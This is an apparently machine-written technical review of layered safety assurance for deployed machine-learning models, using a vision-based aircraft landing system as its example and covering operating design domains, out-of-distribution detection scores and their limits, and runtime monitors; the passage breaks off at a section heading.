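# Layered Assurance for Deployed Machine-Learning Models: Testing, Operating Envelopes and Monitors alongside Out-of-Distribution Detection

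## What does it mean to assure a deployed model in layers?

Layered assurance protects a deployed machine-learning model with several different safeguards, so that one may catch an error another misses. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples, its training data, rather than from rules written by an engineer, so it is hard to predict where it will fail. Engineers usually analyse the conditions the model should work in, test it within those conditions, add monitors for known kinds of failure, and add a detector for inputs unlike the training data. This last safeguard, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, has a large research literature but covers only part of the problem.

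Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, describe a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing. A camera in the nose photographs the runway. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners, and a conventional calculation converts the corners into the aircraft's position. The system could one day help a lone pilot who cannot attend to everything in the last minutes of a flight. It has little room for error because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres out, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*).

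### Three ways an input can cause trouble

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort the images that could make the runway network fail into three kinds. Some come from conditions the system was not designed for, such as a 25-degree bank or a runway without the standard markings. Others fall within the intended conditions but look unlike the training images, for example because a low sun glares off the tarmac. The rest look ordinary, yet the network still puts the box in the wrong place. An OOD detector addresses the unfamiliar images but has no basis for rejecting the ordinary-looking ones.

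The intended conditions make up the *operating envelope*. Standards call it the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later adapted for machine-learning components. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues set four conditions: the runway has its distinctive markings, the aircraft is in the approach cone of exactly one runway, that runway is fully visible, and the landing takes place in clear daylight without fog or rain. The approach cone limits six quantities. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline on either side. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees, and its nose must point between level and 8 degrees down.

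The *training distribution* is the pattern of variation that the training examples come from. For airport images, it includes which airports appear, from which angles, in what light and in what proportions. An input from that distribution is *in-distribution*, and any other input is OOD. If a network was trained on images from one simulator, a new airport in that simulator, seen from a usual angle, would normally count as in-distribution, while a grainy image from a failing camera sensor would not.

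This boundary is vaguer than the definition suggests. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the photographs of a standard image-recognition test in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The paper finds no principled way to decide at which step the pictures stopped being in-distribution, and notes that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in the distribution. Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating the test images that came with the training set as in-distribution and some other collection as OOD.

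Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two ways. A *covariate shift* changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this as a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. A blurred lens has this effect on a runway image, because the runway is still in the same place. A change of image source can have the same effect. In *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026), a runway detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from four other sources. A *semantic shift* brings in content that training never covered. For example, if no training image contained the large painted cross that marks a runway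 as closed, an image with one could meet every condition of the envelope and still have a meaning that the network has no way to express.

Where the model is in fact correct is a separate matter again. Guérin and colleagues define the *model scope* as the set of inputs on which the model's output matches the right answer, or

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the truth. Anything beyond this set is *out-of-model-scope* (OMS). The scope belongs to one particular model, so retraining changes it. It also depends on what engineers agree to call correct. Dario and colleagues accept a box only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. Most applications ask for 50%, and under that looser rule the very same network would have a larger scope. Nobody can map the scope in full, because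 that would take the right answer for every possible image. Valentin and colleagues apply the phrase "out-of-model-scope" more narrowly, to images in which the network has not picked up enough of the features that matter for the task. Guérin and colleagues' definition takes in every wrong output, whatever the cause.

A *monitor* is a component that runs beside the model and accepts or rejects its inputs or outputs. If the network draws a box around a taxiway instead of the runway and the monitor accepts it, that is a *miss*, and a wrong position may reach the flight controls. If the network boxes the runway correctly in an unusually bright image but the monitor rejects the result, that is a *false alarm*, and the aircraft loses a good position estimate.

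### How the regions overlap

If every possible image is a point on a map, the envelope is one region of that map. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution wholly inside the envelope, because engineers generally collect training data to represent it. This is more an ideal than a description of practice. Their own training images came from LARD, an open collection of runway pictures, and only 7,868 of the 12,212 they checked lay inside the approach cone. They removed the rest before training.

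The model scope partly overlaps the other two regions. It includes most of the training distribution, but excludes some familiar-looking images on which the model makes errors. It also extends beyond that distribution, because networks often generalise to inputs unlike those they trained on. The scope can extend beyond the envelope as well. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector with only the runways inside their envelope as targets, and it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways just outside.

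An OOD detector that sorted every image perfectly into familiar and unfamiliar would still accept all the errors in the gaps, which are misses, and reject all the correct outputs in the spill, which are false alarms. Guérin and colleagues allow one exception. When an object belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, every answer it can give is wrong, so rejecting the input loses no correct output, though the misses in the gaps remain.

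Hodge and colleagues make similar distinctions for a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the envelope. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the envelope, but in a part the data cover poorly. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers tuned training for the best overall score. The respective remedies are to keep the car out of China, collect more pictures, and change the training. Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" for all three cases, whereas Dario and colleagues reserve it for unfamiliar inputs inside the envelope. Whether it is true that OOD detection "handles" some hazard can therefore depend on which definition is used.

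### The Software Engineering Institute's recommendation

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) helps the US Department of Defense judge AI systems before it fields them. In SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection*, Eric Heim and Cole Frank call out-of-distribution detection "a last line of defense". They argue that developers should also test rigorously, build monitors for known failure modes, and analyse where the model should work and where its reliability is unknown. A *failure mode* is a way the model can go wrong, such as losing the runway for a few video frames during a steady approach.

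They reason that every detector rests on assumptions about what is normal, and that developers can seldom verify those assumptions for all the changes a deployed system may encounter. They conclude that probably no method will catch every unreliable prediction. In the runway case, for example, the OOD detector that Dario and colleagues built measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edge. It flags the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. The assumption is that a troublesome image will be extreme in at least one of these properties. An image with glare probably would be, but one showing a closure cross on an otherwise normal runway probably would not. More elaborate detectors rest on subtler assumptions, which are harder to state and no easier to check.

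A developer can measure a detector's false alarm rate by running it on ordinary data, but can't measure its detection rate as reliably, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) draws this distinction and contrasts such detectors with simpler checks whose effect can be included in a calculation. Its example is a component meant for cars in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use consists of driving abroad, and a location check catches 99% of that, the check alone catches $0.5 \times 0.99 = 49.5\%$ of out-of-scope use. The "half" comes from analysis and expert opinion and could be wrong, but a reviewer can see the figure and dispute it, which isn't possible with a detection rate measured on an arbitrary set of odd images.

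"Last" here is best read as meaning that we should rely on the OOD detector least, not that it should run last. In Dario and colleagues' system, the detector examines each image before the network runs. The SEI advice matters most when the network gets an ordinary-looking image wrong, because an OOD detector that looks only at the image has no evidence of the error. Testing can estimate how often such errors happen, and a failure-mode monitor may detect one if a box jumps or vanishes between frames.

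### Defence in depth and its condition

Safety engineers call the general strategy *defence in depth*. It had a long history in nuclear safety before 1988, when, according to Yllera, a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first described its five levels. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, lists them: prevent departures from normal operation, detect and control any that occur, protect the reactor core, limit the consequences of an accident, and limit the radiological consequences. The agency's advisers returned to the subject in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which calls for "layers of overlapping provisions", so that if one fails, another compensates before anyone comes to harm.

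The best-known picture of layered defence is James Reason's row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a barrier with holes that open and close at random, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, and harm follows when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the front line. Others are latent and come from management decisions or flawed design, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains. Aviation safety and healthcare both use the model, according to *Immediate fall prevention*.

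The protection depends on the holes not lining up. IAEA slides accordingly list the independent effectiveness of the levels as a necessary element of the strategy. For two monitors A and B, the chance that an error gets past both is

$$P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}).$$

If monitors A and B each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If B misses every error that A misses, 10% still get past both, and B adds only false alarms.

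Reason's picture fits machine learning badly because its holes open at random, whereas the safeguards around a model tend to share their origins. In Dario and colleagues' study, the same training images were used to train the network, set the OOD detector's thresholds and define normal activity inside the network for a third monitor. Those images came from a single generator, Google Earth Studio, and the test images were synthetic too. If the generator renders some feature of real runways wrongly, the network may make an error and the safeguards may all miss it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which a single condition defeats several safeguards at once.

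One layer may stop an input that another lets through. The written envelope excludes fog, but the monitor that checks the envelope had no weather data and could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, so a foggy image would pass it. The OOD detector works from the image itself and might still stop it. Experiments are needed to show how much such differences help. On ordinary test images, the three monitors together stopped a little under half of the network's errors.

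The layers also act at different times. Engineers analyse the envelope and test the model before release. This work can keep a bad model out of the aircraft, or a good one away from unsuitable airports, but it cannot catch a wrong box during an approach. It also cannot supply all the evidence needed. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and Valentin and colleagues report that, according to its software standard, testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

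Monitors act on each input. Engineers write the envelope before release, and a monitor can then check each image's circumstances against it. In Dario and colleagues' arrangement, an image goes through the envelope check and the OOD detector, then the network processes it, and a final monitor checks inside the network for signs of an error. A rejection at any of these points leaves the aircraft without a position from the camera, so a *fallback*, such as another navigation aid or a pilot flying by hand, has to be ready beforehand to take over.

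## Why can no single out-of-distribution detector be relied on?

An OOD detector turns each input into a single number, its *score*, and compares that number with a fixed *threshold*. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write the rule as

$$G(x,\lambda)=\begin{cases}\text{in-distribution} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda,\\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

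where $S(x)$ is the score of input $x$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold. The detector in the runway system computes its scores from the pixels. Most of the research literature takes them from inside a neural network that already does another job, usually sorting images into classes. Such *post-hoc* detectors are popular because they need neither retraining nor examples of OOD inputs.

### From an input to a decision

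A classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers convert the image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the *features* $e(x)$. The last layer converts the features into one number per class, the *logit* $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}.$$

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the probability of the class the network favours:

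$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c\, p(c\mid x).$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the probability a network assigns to its most likely class as a detection score, in the hope that it will be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016, and it remains competitive with far more elaborate scores.

The *energy* score uses the logits before the softmax function rescales them:

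$$E(x)=-\log\sum_c \exp f_c(x).$$

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the detector accepts an input when $-E(x)$ is above the threshold. MSP and energy can disagree. Suppose a model assigns three classes the logits 5, 1 and 0 for one image, and 15, 11 and 10 for another. The differences between the logits are the same, so MSP is 0.976 for both images. The energies are about $-5$ and $-15$, so an energy detector may accept the second image and reject the first.

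The *Mahalanobis distance* ignores the logits and uses the features:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the features' normal variation, so a small departure counts heavily in directions where the training features hardly vary.

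Researchers mostly compare detectors by two figures. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a ranking probability. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it in effect as

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(S(x)>S(x')\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(S(x)=S(x')\big),$$

where $x$ is a random in-distribution input and $x'$ a random OOD input. A value of 1 means that every familiar input outscores every unfamiliar one, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

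The AUROC covers all thresholds at once, whereas a deployed system has to use one. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. That threshold rejects the other 5% of in-distribution inputs, and most of those rejections will be false alarms if the model is accurate.

An engineer who compares detectors only by AUROC can miss a large difference in FPR95. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports one detector with an AUROC of 81.9% and an FPR95 of 60% on one image collection, and another with an AUROC of 82.0% and an FPR95 of 87% on a different collection.

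### What the scores measure

MSP and energy depend on how strongly the network favours its known classes, and the Mahalanobis score depends on how unusual the features are. None of the three formulas includes the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that these quantities only sometimes reflect how unfamiliar an input is, and that no adjustment to the formulas will fix this.

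Their simplest demonstration uses a small network trained on pictures of planes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs and tried to detect them by Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had strengthened the features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of those features with cats. The task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the network mapped both animals to the same part of the feature space. A network trained to draw boxes around runways could fail in the same way on a runway with a painted closure cross, if the cross doesn't affect where the box should go.

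To find out how often in-distribution and OOD features coincide in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, including OOD training examples that a real detector would not have. On the harder OOD collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. The problem shrinks only slowly as networks grow. For a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a collection of unfamiliar objects was still more than five percentage points short of perfect. The paper calls this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. However, a detector without OOD examples is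 unlikely to find such a boundary.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, and a second experiment explains much of the difference. The features usually contain some directions that separate familiar from unfamiliar images and many that do not, and the Mahalanobis formula cannot distinguish the two. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed OOD images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for detecting unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at detecting unfamiliar textures and species.

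*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports the same pattern for another kind of detector, which switches off parts of a network and measures how its features respond. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled OOD examples separated them from in-distribution data with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted to in-distribution data alone matched it. The feature responses contained the information needed to identify OOD inputs, but using it required knowing in advance what to look for.

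Balachandran also shows that a flawed benchmark can make a detector look bad. One detector had scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The benchmark labelled memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of normal documents. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and the detector's examples and retrained, the AUROC was 0.911. This flaw probably does not explain the results of Li and colleagues, whose small network never trained on dogs and whose ImageNet tests drew OOD images from separate collections. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of collections for signs of the same flaw, and the check flagged only one pair, which was already known to be hard.

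Scores based on the network's confidence also do not reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones whose label is ambiguous. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor could reasonably carry several ImageNet labels, so the network divides its probability among them and MSP is low, even though the picture is ordinary. When Li and colleagues compared such multi-label photographs with unfamiliar objects, the confidence-based scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

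Networks can also be confident about inputs that belong to none of their classes. ImageNet networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, and every confidence-based score performed at about chance level. Across 14 networks and several OOD collections, these scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. A language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 above 92% on two other collections of sentence pairs.

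Several popular remedies have the same difficulty. Training the network to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection on most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed only in appearance and still had a correct answer. Another remedy adds an "anything else" class, which worked for things that resembled its own examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

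A third approach is to model the density $p(x)$ of the training data directly and reject improbable inputs. A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows that a more accurate density model can give worse detection. Let familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by their exact density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model that centres the familiar inputs far to the left gives 0.921, the best possible here, because it ranks inputs from left to right and the unfamiliar ones tend to lie further right. The best score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie as well as on the familiar distribution.

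These experiments show that post-hoc detection works when the features a network learned for its task also happen to distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones.

### Why the winner keeps changing

If success depends on such a match, the best detector should change from one setting to the next. De la Jara and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, networks that learn to match images with captions. The user supplies a list of class names, and the model measures how well an image matches each one. Changing the task therefore requires no retraining, so users may be inclined to apply the detector that did best on ImageNet to every task.

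The researchers applied seven detectors to 17 image collections using one such model, CLIP. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one collection. The results below are for five of the detectors. *MaxLogit* uses the largest logit as its score. *NegLabel* adds thousands of dictionary words unrelated to the class names and checks whether the image matches those words better than the class names.

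| FPR95 (%), lower is better | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 68 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| Paintings | 89 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 87 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 70 |
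| Worst of 16 collections | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

Mahalanobis distance had the best average, 34.9%, and was almost perfect on satellite images and digits, but it accepted 96% of the OOD images on ImageNet. NegLabel was the best of the seven detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100 and digits.

The paper traces much of this to two properties of the logits. The *level* is how well the image matches its best class in absolute terms, and the *sharpness* is how far that class stands out from the others. Softmax scores discard the level, so logits of 5, 1, 0 and 15, 11, 10 give the same scores. On bird photographs, the level separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, so MaxLogit does well and MSP does not. A satellite image resembles no caption closely, so no class stands out even when the image is familiar, and sharpness is useless. NegLabel depends instead on whether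 its dictionary contains words for the unfamiliar things that turn up.

The best detector also depends on the model. In a companion test on 13 tasks, the researchers replaced CLIP with two other vision-language models, and the best detector changed in seven.

The 80% figure needs some qualification because many of the 17 collections shared a single pool of OOD images, some of which may show things that belong to a collection's own classes. Accepting those images is not a mistake, so the count of total failures may be somewhat inflated. On five standard benchmarks with more carefully chosen OOD images, MaxLogit and one other detector kept FPR95 below 80% on all five. The reversals are still real, since FPR95 reached 97% for Energy, 97% for Mahalanobis and 89% for NegLabel on their worst benchmarks.

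Changing how a single network is trained can have a similar effect. Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that had the same architecture and were all trained on ImageNet, but with different training recipes. They tested 21 detectors on each version against eight OOD datasets. No detector was best throughout. SCALE had the best average rank, at about 5 out of 21.

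In a statistical breakdown of the AUROC results, the kind of OOD input explained 34% of the variation. The pairing of detector and training recipe explained 21%, far more than either did separately. Some detectors rely on properties of conventionally trained networks. ReAct, for example, clips unusually high activations, and it loses its advantage when a training recipe changes the pattern of activations.

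When developers retrain a network to make it more accurate, evidence for a detector collected with the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. Detection tended to improve with the network's accuracy up to the 76% of the standard recipe, then declined slightly on average. The decline varied a great deal between detectors.

One response is to predict which detectors will suit a given network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured how tightly each class clusters in the feature space and how well the clusters line up with the last layer. From eight such measurements, and no OOD data for the new network, they predicted a shortlist of about 8 suitable detectors out of 22. When they transferred the method from one convolutional network (the older type of image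 classifier) to another, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the true best was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any fixed choice.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because someone still has to pick one detector from the shortlist. But a random shortlist of the same length did worse, so the measurements are informative. So far, the method works only between closely related networks. On ImageNet networks and on vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, the predicted shortlist was about as good as a random one.

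### Is the problem solvable in principle?

Better detectors may narrow these gaps, but there are mathematical limits to how much. Fang and colleagues, extending a 2022 paper, studied when OOD detection is *learnable*. Roughly, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error for every distribution in an agreed family. The family can include every possible distribution in ordinary classification, but not in OOD detection, because the algorithm sees only in-distribution examples during training.

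Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, because the same input could have come from either. It can remain unlearnable even when they do not overlap. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that the non-overlapping case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take about $10^{7398}$ forms, so the guarantee does not help in practice someone with 50,000 training images. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally.

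*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers a weaker standard of learnability, in which the algorithm must eventually succeed in every case in the family, but no fixed number of examples has to be enough for all of them. Even under this standard, detection is not learnable when all one knows is that the two distributions do not overlap, because any finite set of training examples leaves gaps between its points that unfamiliar inputs could fill.

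Their positive result holds when every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. Any input within $\tau$ of a training example must then be familiar, so the detector can accept exactly those inputs. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. That number grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions, and images have thousands.

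Both papers thus support detection for inputs that differ clearly from the training data (*far-OOD*), such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of photographs. The guarantees do not extend to *near-OOD* inputs, such as an unknown breed of dog shown to a classifier of other breeds. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the theorems imply because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. That may well be true, but it is another assumption that developers can seldom verify.

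Another limit concerns the score itself and holds however much training data there is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that a detector with a single score cannot detect certain changes in its inputs. For example, a detector might score runway images by their average brightness, with both wet and dry runways among the images of any given brightness. If wet runways become more common at every level of brightness while the number of images at each level stays the same, the detector will reject exactly as many images as before, whatever its threshold, even if the network makes twice as many errors on wet runways.

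This argument proves that such changes exist but does not show that they are common. The construction changes only the proportions of inputs that the training distribution could already produce, but it applies to any summary that gives many different inputs the same value. A second score can detect more of these changes but cannot detect all of them.

### What a perfect detector would still miss

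Even a detector that perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs would let through a network's errors on the familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector to measure how many of the network's errors it would stop. They used the benchmark's labels, which mark the images that are out-of-distribution, as the detector's decisions.

They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of OOD images and tested two network architectures on every pairing, which made 54 scenarios. A third of the scenarios used new classes, a third used images that the team had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and a third used *adversarial attacks*, tiny changes designed to make a network fail. In each scenario they measured the share of the network's errors that the perfect detector would reject.

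New classes are the most favourable case, since rejecting them never discards a correct output. Even there, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, so in most of these scenarios a detector that identified out-of-distribution images perfectly still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The perfect detector missed more in the other two groups, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

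The 7% should not be carried over to a deployed system, because it depends on the mix of inputs. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $r_{\text{out}}$ the network's error rate on them, and $r_{\text{in}}$ its error rate on the rest. A perfect detector catches the fraction

$$\frac{\pi\, r_{\text{out}}}{\pi\, r_{\text{out}}+(1-\pi)\, r_{\text{in}}}$$

of all errors. If half the inputs are OOD and all of those go wrong, while 5% of the rest go wrong, the detector catches about 95% of the errors.

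Most deployed systems probably receive unfamiliar inputs much less often. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the error rates stay the same, the model gets all 100 OOD inputs wrong, along with 495 of the other 9,900. The perfect detector would then catch 100 of 595 errors, or 17%. A benchmark with many OOD inputs can therefore greatly overstate the share of errors a detector would catch in service.

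The result is worse if the network often classifies the unfamiliar inputs correctly. Suppose the 100 OOD inputs are brightened photographs that the network classifies with 80% accuracy. The detector then catches 20 of 515 errors, about 4%, and also rejects 80 correct outputs.

Real detectors can also be good at recognising OOD inputs but bad at finding the network's errors. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well the scores from three detectors distinguished OOD images from familiar ones, and wrong answers from right ones on familiar images. One detector, GRAM, compares statistics from many layers of the network. Its AUROC for detecting OOD images was about 90% whether or not the network had classified the familiar images correctly, which is ideal behaviour for an OOD detector. However, its AUROC for finding errors was 50.03%, which is about chance.

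MSP showed almost the opposite pattern. It detected errors with an AUROC of about 85%. It separated OOD images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 91% when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 68% when it had misclassified them. This is a defect in an OOD detector, because MSP confuses hard images with unfamiliar ones, but it is partly an advantage for someone who wants to stop wrong outputs on both kinds of image.

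*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did relatively poorly at detecting a model's own errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at detecting errors on familiar images, while other families of detector usually performed best on unfamiliar ones.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge every monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects. The six monitors they compared ranked differently on this measure than on OOD detection. They also point out that developers usually fit detectors by treating all training images as examples of normal input, even those the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the team left such images out, one simple detector caught slightly more errors,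 77% instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

### What detectors can still contribute

OOD detectors are still often excellent when the shift is strong, which is also where the theory is most encouraging. With handwritten digits as the familiar images, the Mahalanobis detector of de la Jara and colleagues accepted only 0.2% of the OOD images on the standard benchmark. Jaziri and colleagues found high AUROC values for a range of detectors on standard shifts away from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A detector that reliably catches a failed sensor or an image from the wrong camera is worth having, because such events may be rare but can ruin every output until someone notices.

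Rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the model would have got right can also be reasonable, because nobody knows whether an output is right when deciding whether to use it. Guérin and colleagues count such rejections as a loss, which they are in hindsight. But tests measure the model's accuracy on the kinds of input in the test set and provide little evidence about other kinds. An airline might reasonably refuse a position estimate from an image unlike any in the tests, even if the estimate would probably have been good, provided that the pilot has another way to land.

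The argument for precaution is weaker where the fallback is risky or harmless changes are frequent. Li and colleagues give the example of medical images that vary between hospitals, where users want a model to handle the variation. A detector that rejected every image from a new scanner would prevent the model from doing so. Whether precaution is right therefore depends on what happens after a rejection, and the detector's score contains no information about that.

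The most practical reply is to combine scores. Since level and sharpness fail on different images, de la Jara and colleagues built a rule that uses both along with any existing detector. They take 1,000 familiar images and work out where a new image would rank among them on each of the three scores. The smallest of the three percentiles becomes the final score:

$$G(x)=\min\{U_B(x),\,U_L(x),\,U_S(x)\},$$

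where $U_B$, $U_L$ and $U_S$ are the percentiles for the existing detector, the level and the sharpness. An image at the 60th percentile on the first, the 40th on the second and the 1st on the third gets a score of 1 and will probably fail. With an average, the two normal values would have hidden the abnormal one.

On the five standard benchmarks, the rule lowered the average FPR95 of every detector tested. A softmax score went from 42.6% to 30.5%, energy from 68.0% to 32.1%, and Mahalanobis distance from 40.0% to 21.7%. The rule also made the initial choice of detector matter less. Among the five detectors that needed only class names, the gap between best and worst fell from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3. Adding random noise as another score raised the softmax detector's FPR95 to 54.1%, so extra caution alone does not explain the gain.

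One limit of the rule is that it was developed on smaller versions of the same five benchmarks. With three detectors on nine versions of the vision-language models, it made results worse in 55 of 135 cases, once by 16 percentage points. This happens when one noisy score is enough to reject images that a good detector would have classified correctly. A milder version, which gives the original detector two-thirds of the weight, never lowered results by more than about one point, but its average gain was only 1.5 points. Even with the full rule, every detector accepted between 42% and 57% of the OOD images on ImageNet.

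Not every combination works as well. Li and colleagues added the MSP and Mahalanobis scores together and found that the sum improved detection of unfamiliar textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on two other datasets. If familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart. This is a reason to use other methods too, such as monitors that search the network's internal features for signs of a known failure.

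Combining scores can also catch errors that a perfect OOD detector would miss. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score to reject unfamiliar inputs and MSP to reject likely errors, each with its own threshold. The paper's F1 score is high only if most accepted outputs are correct and the system delivers correct outputs for most familiar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding the best second score to MSP raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 with far-OOD images, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 with near-OOD images.

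Those figures assume the best possible thresholds, which the researchers found by trying every pair on the test images, so adding a second score could never make the result worse. In a more realistic trial, they chose the thresholds using small photographs of new classes and then tested on handwritten digits, a different kind of unfamiliar image. The two scores together reached an F1 of 26.0, about one point above the 24.9 of the better single score. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9, so not knowing which unfamiliar images would arrive lowered F1 by about six points.

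## How is a model's operating envelope defined and checked?

Developers use a model's operating envelope to guide what data they collect, what they test and, later, what a monitor rejects. In driving automation, where the idea began, the usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. Torens, Gupta and colleagues quote its definition in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

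EASA's version for aircraft is stricter because developers have to state the distribution of each parameter's values as well as their range. A camera system that flew mostly at dusk could stay within every range and still depart from the intended distribution. The range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another, so the envelope need not be a simple box.

### Separate envelopes for the system and the model

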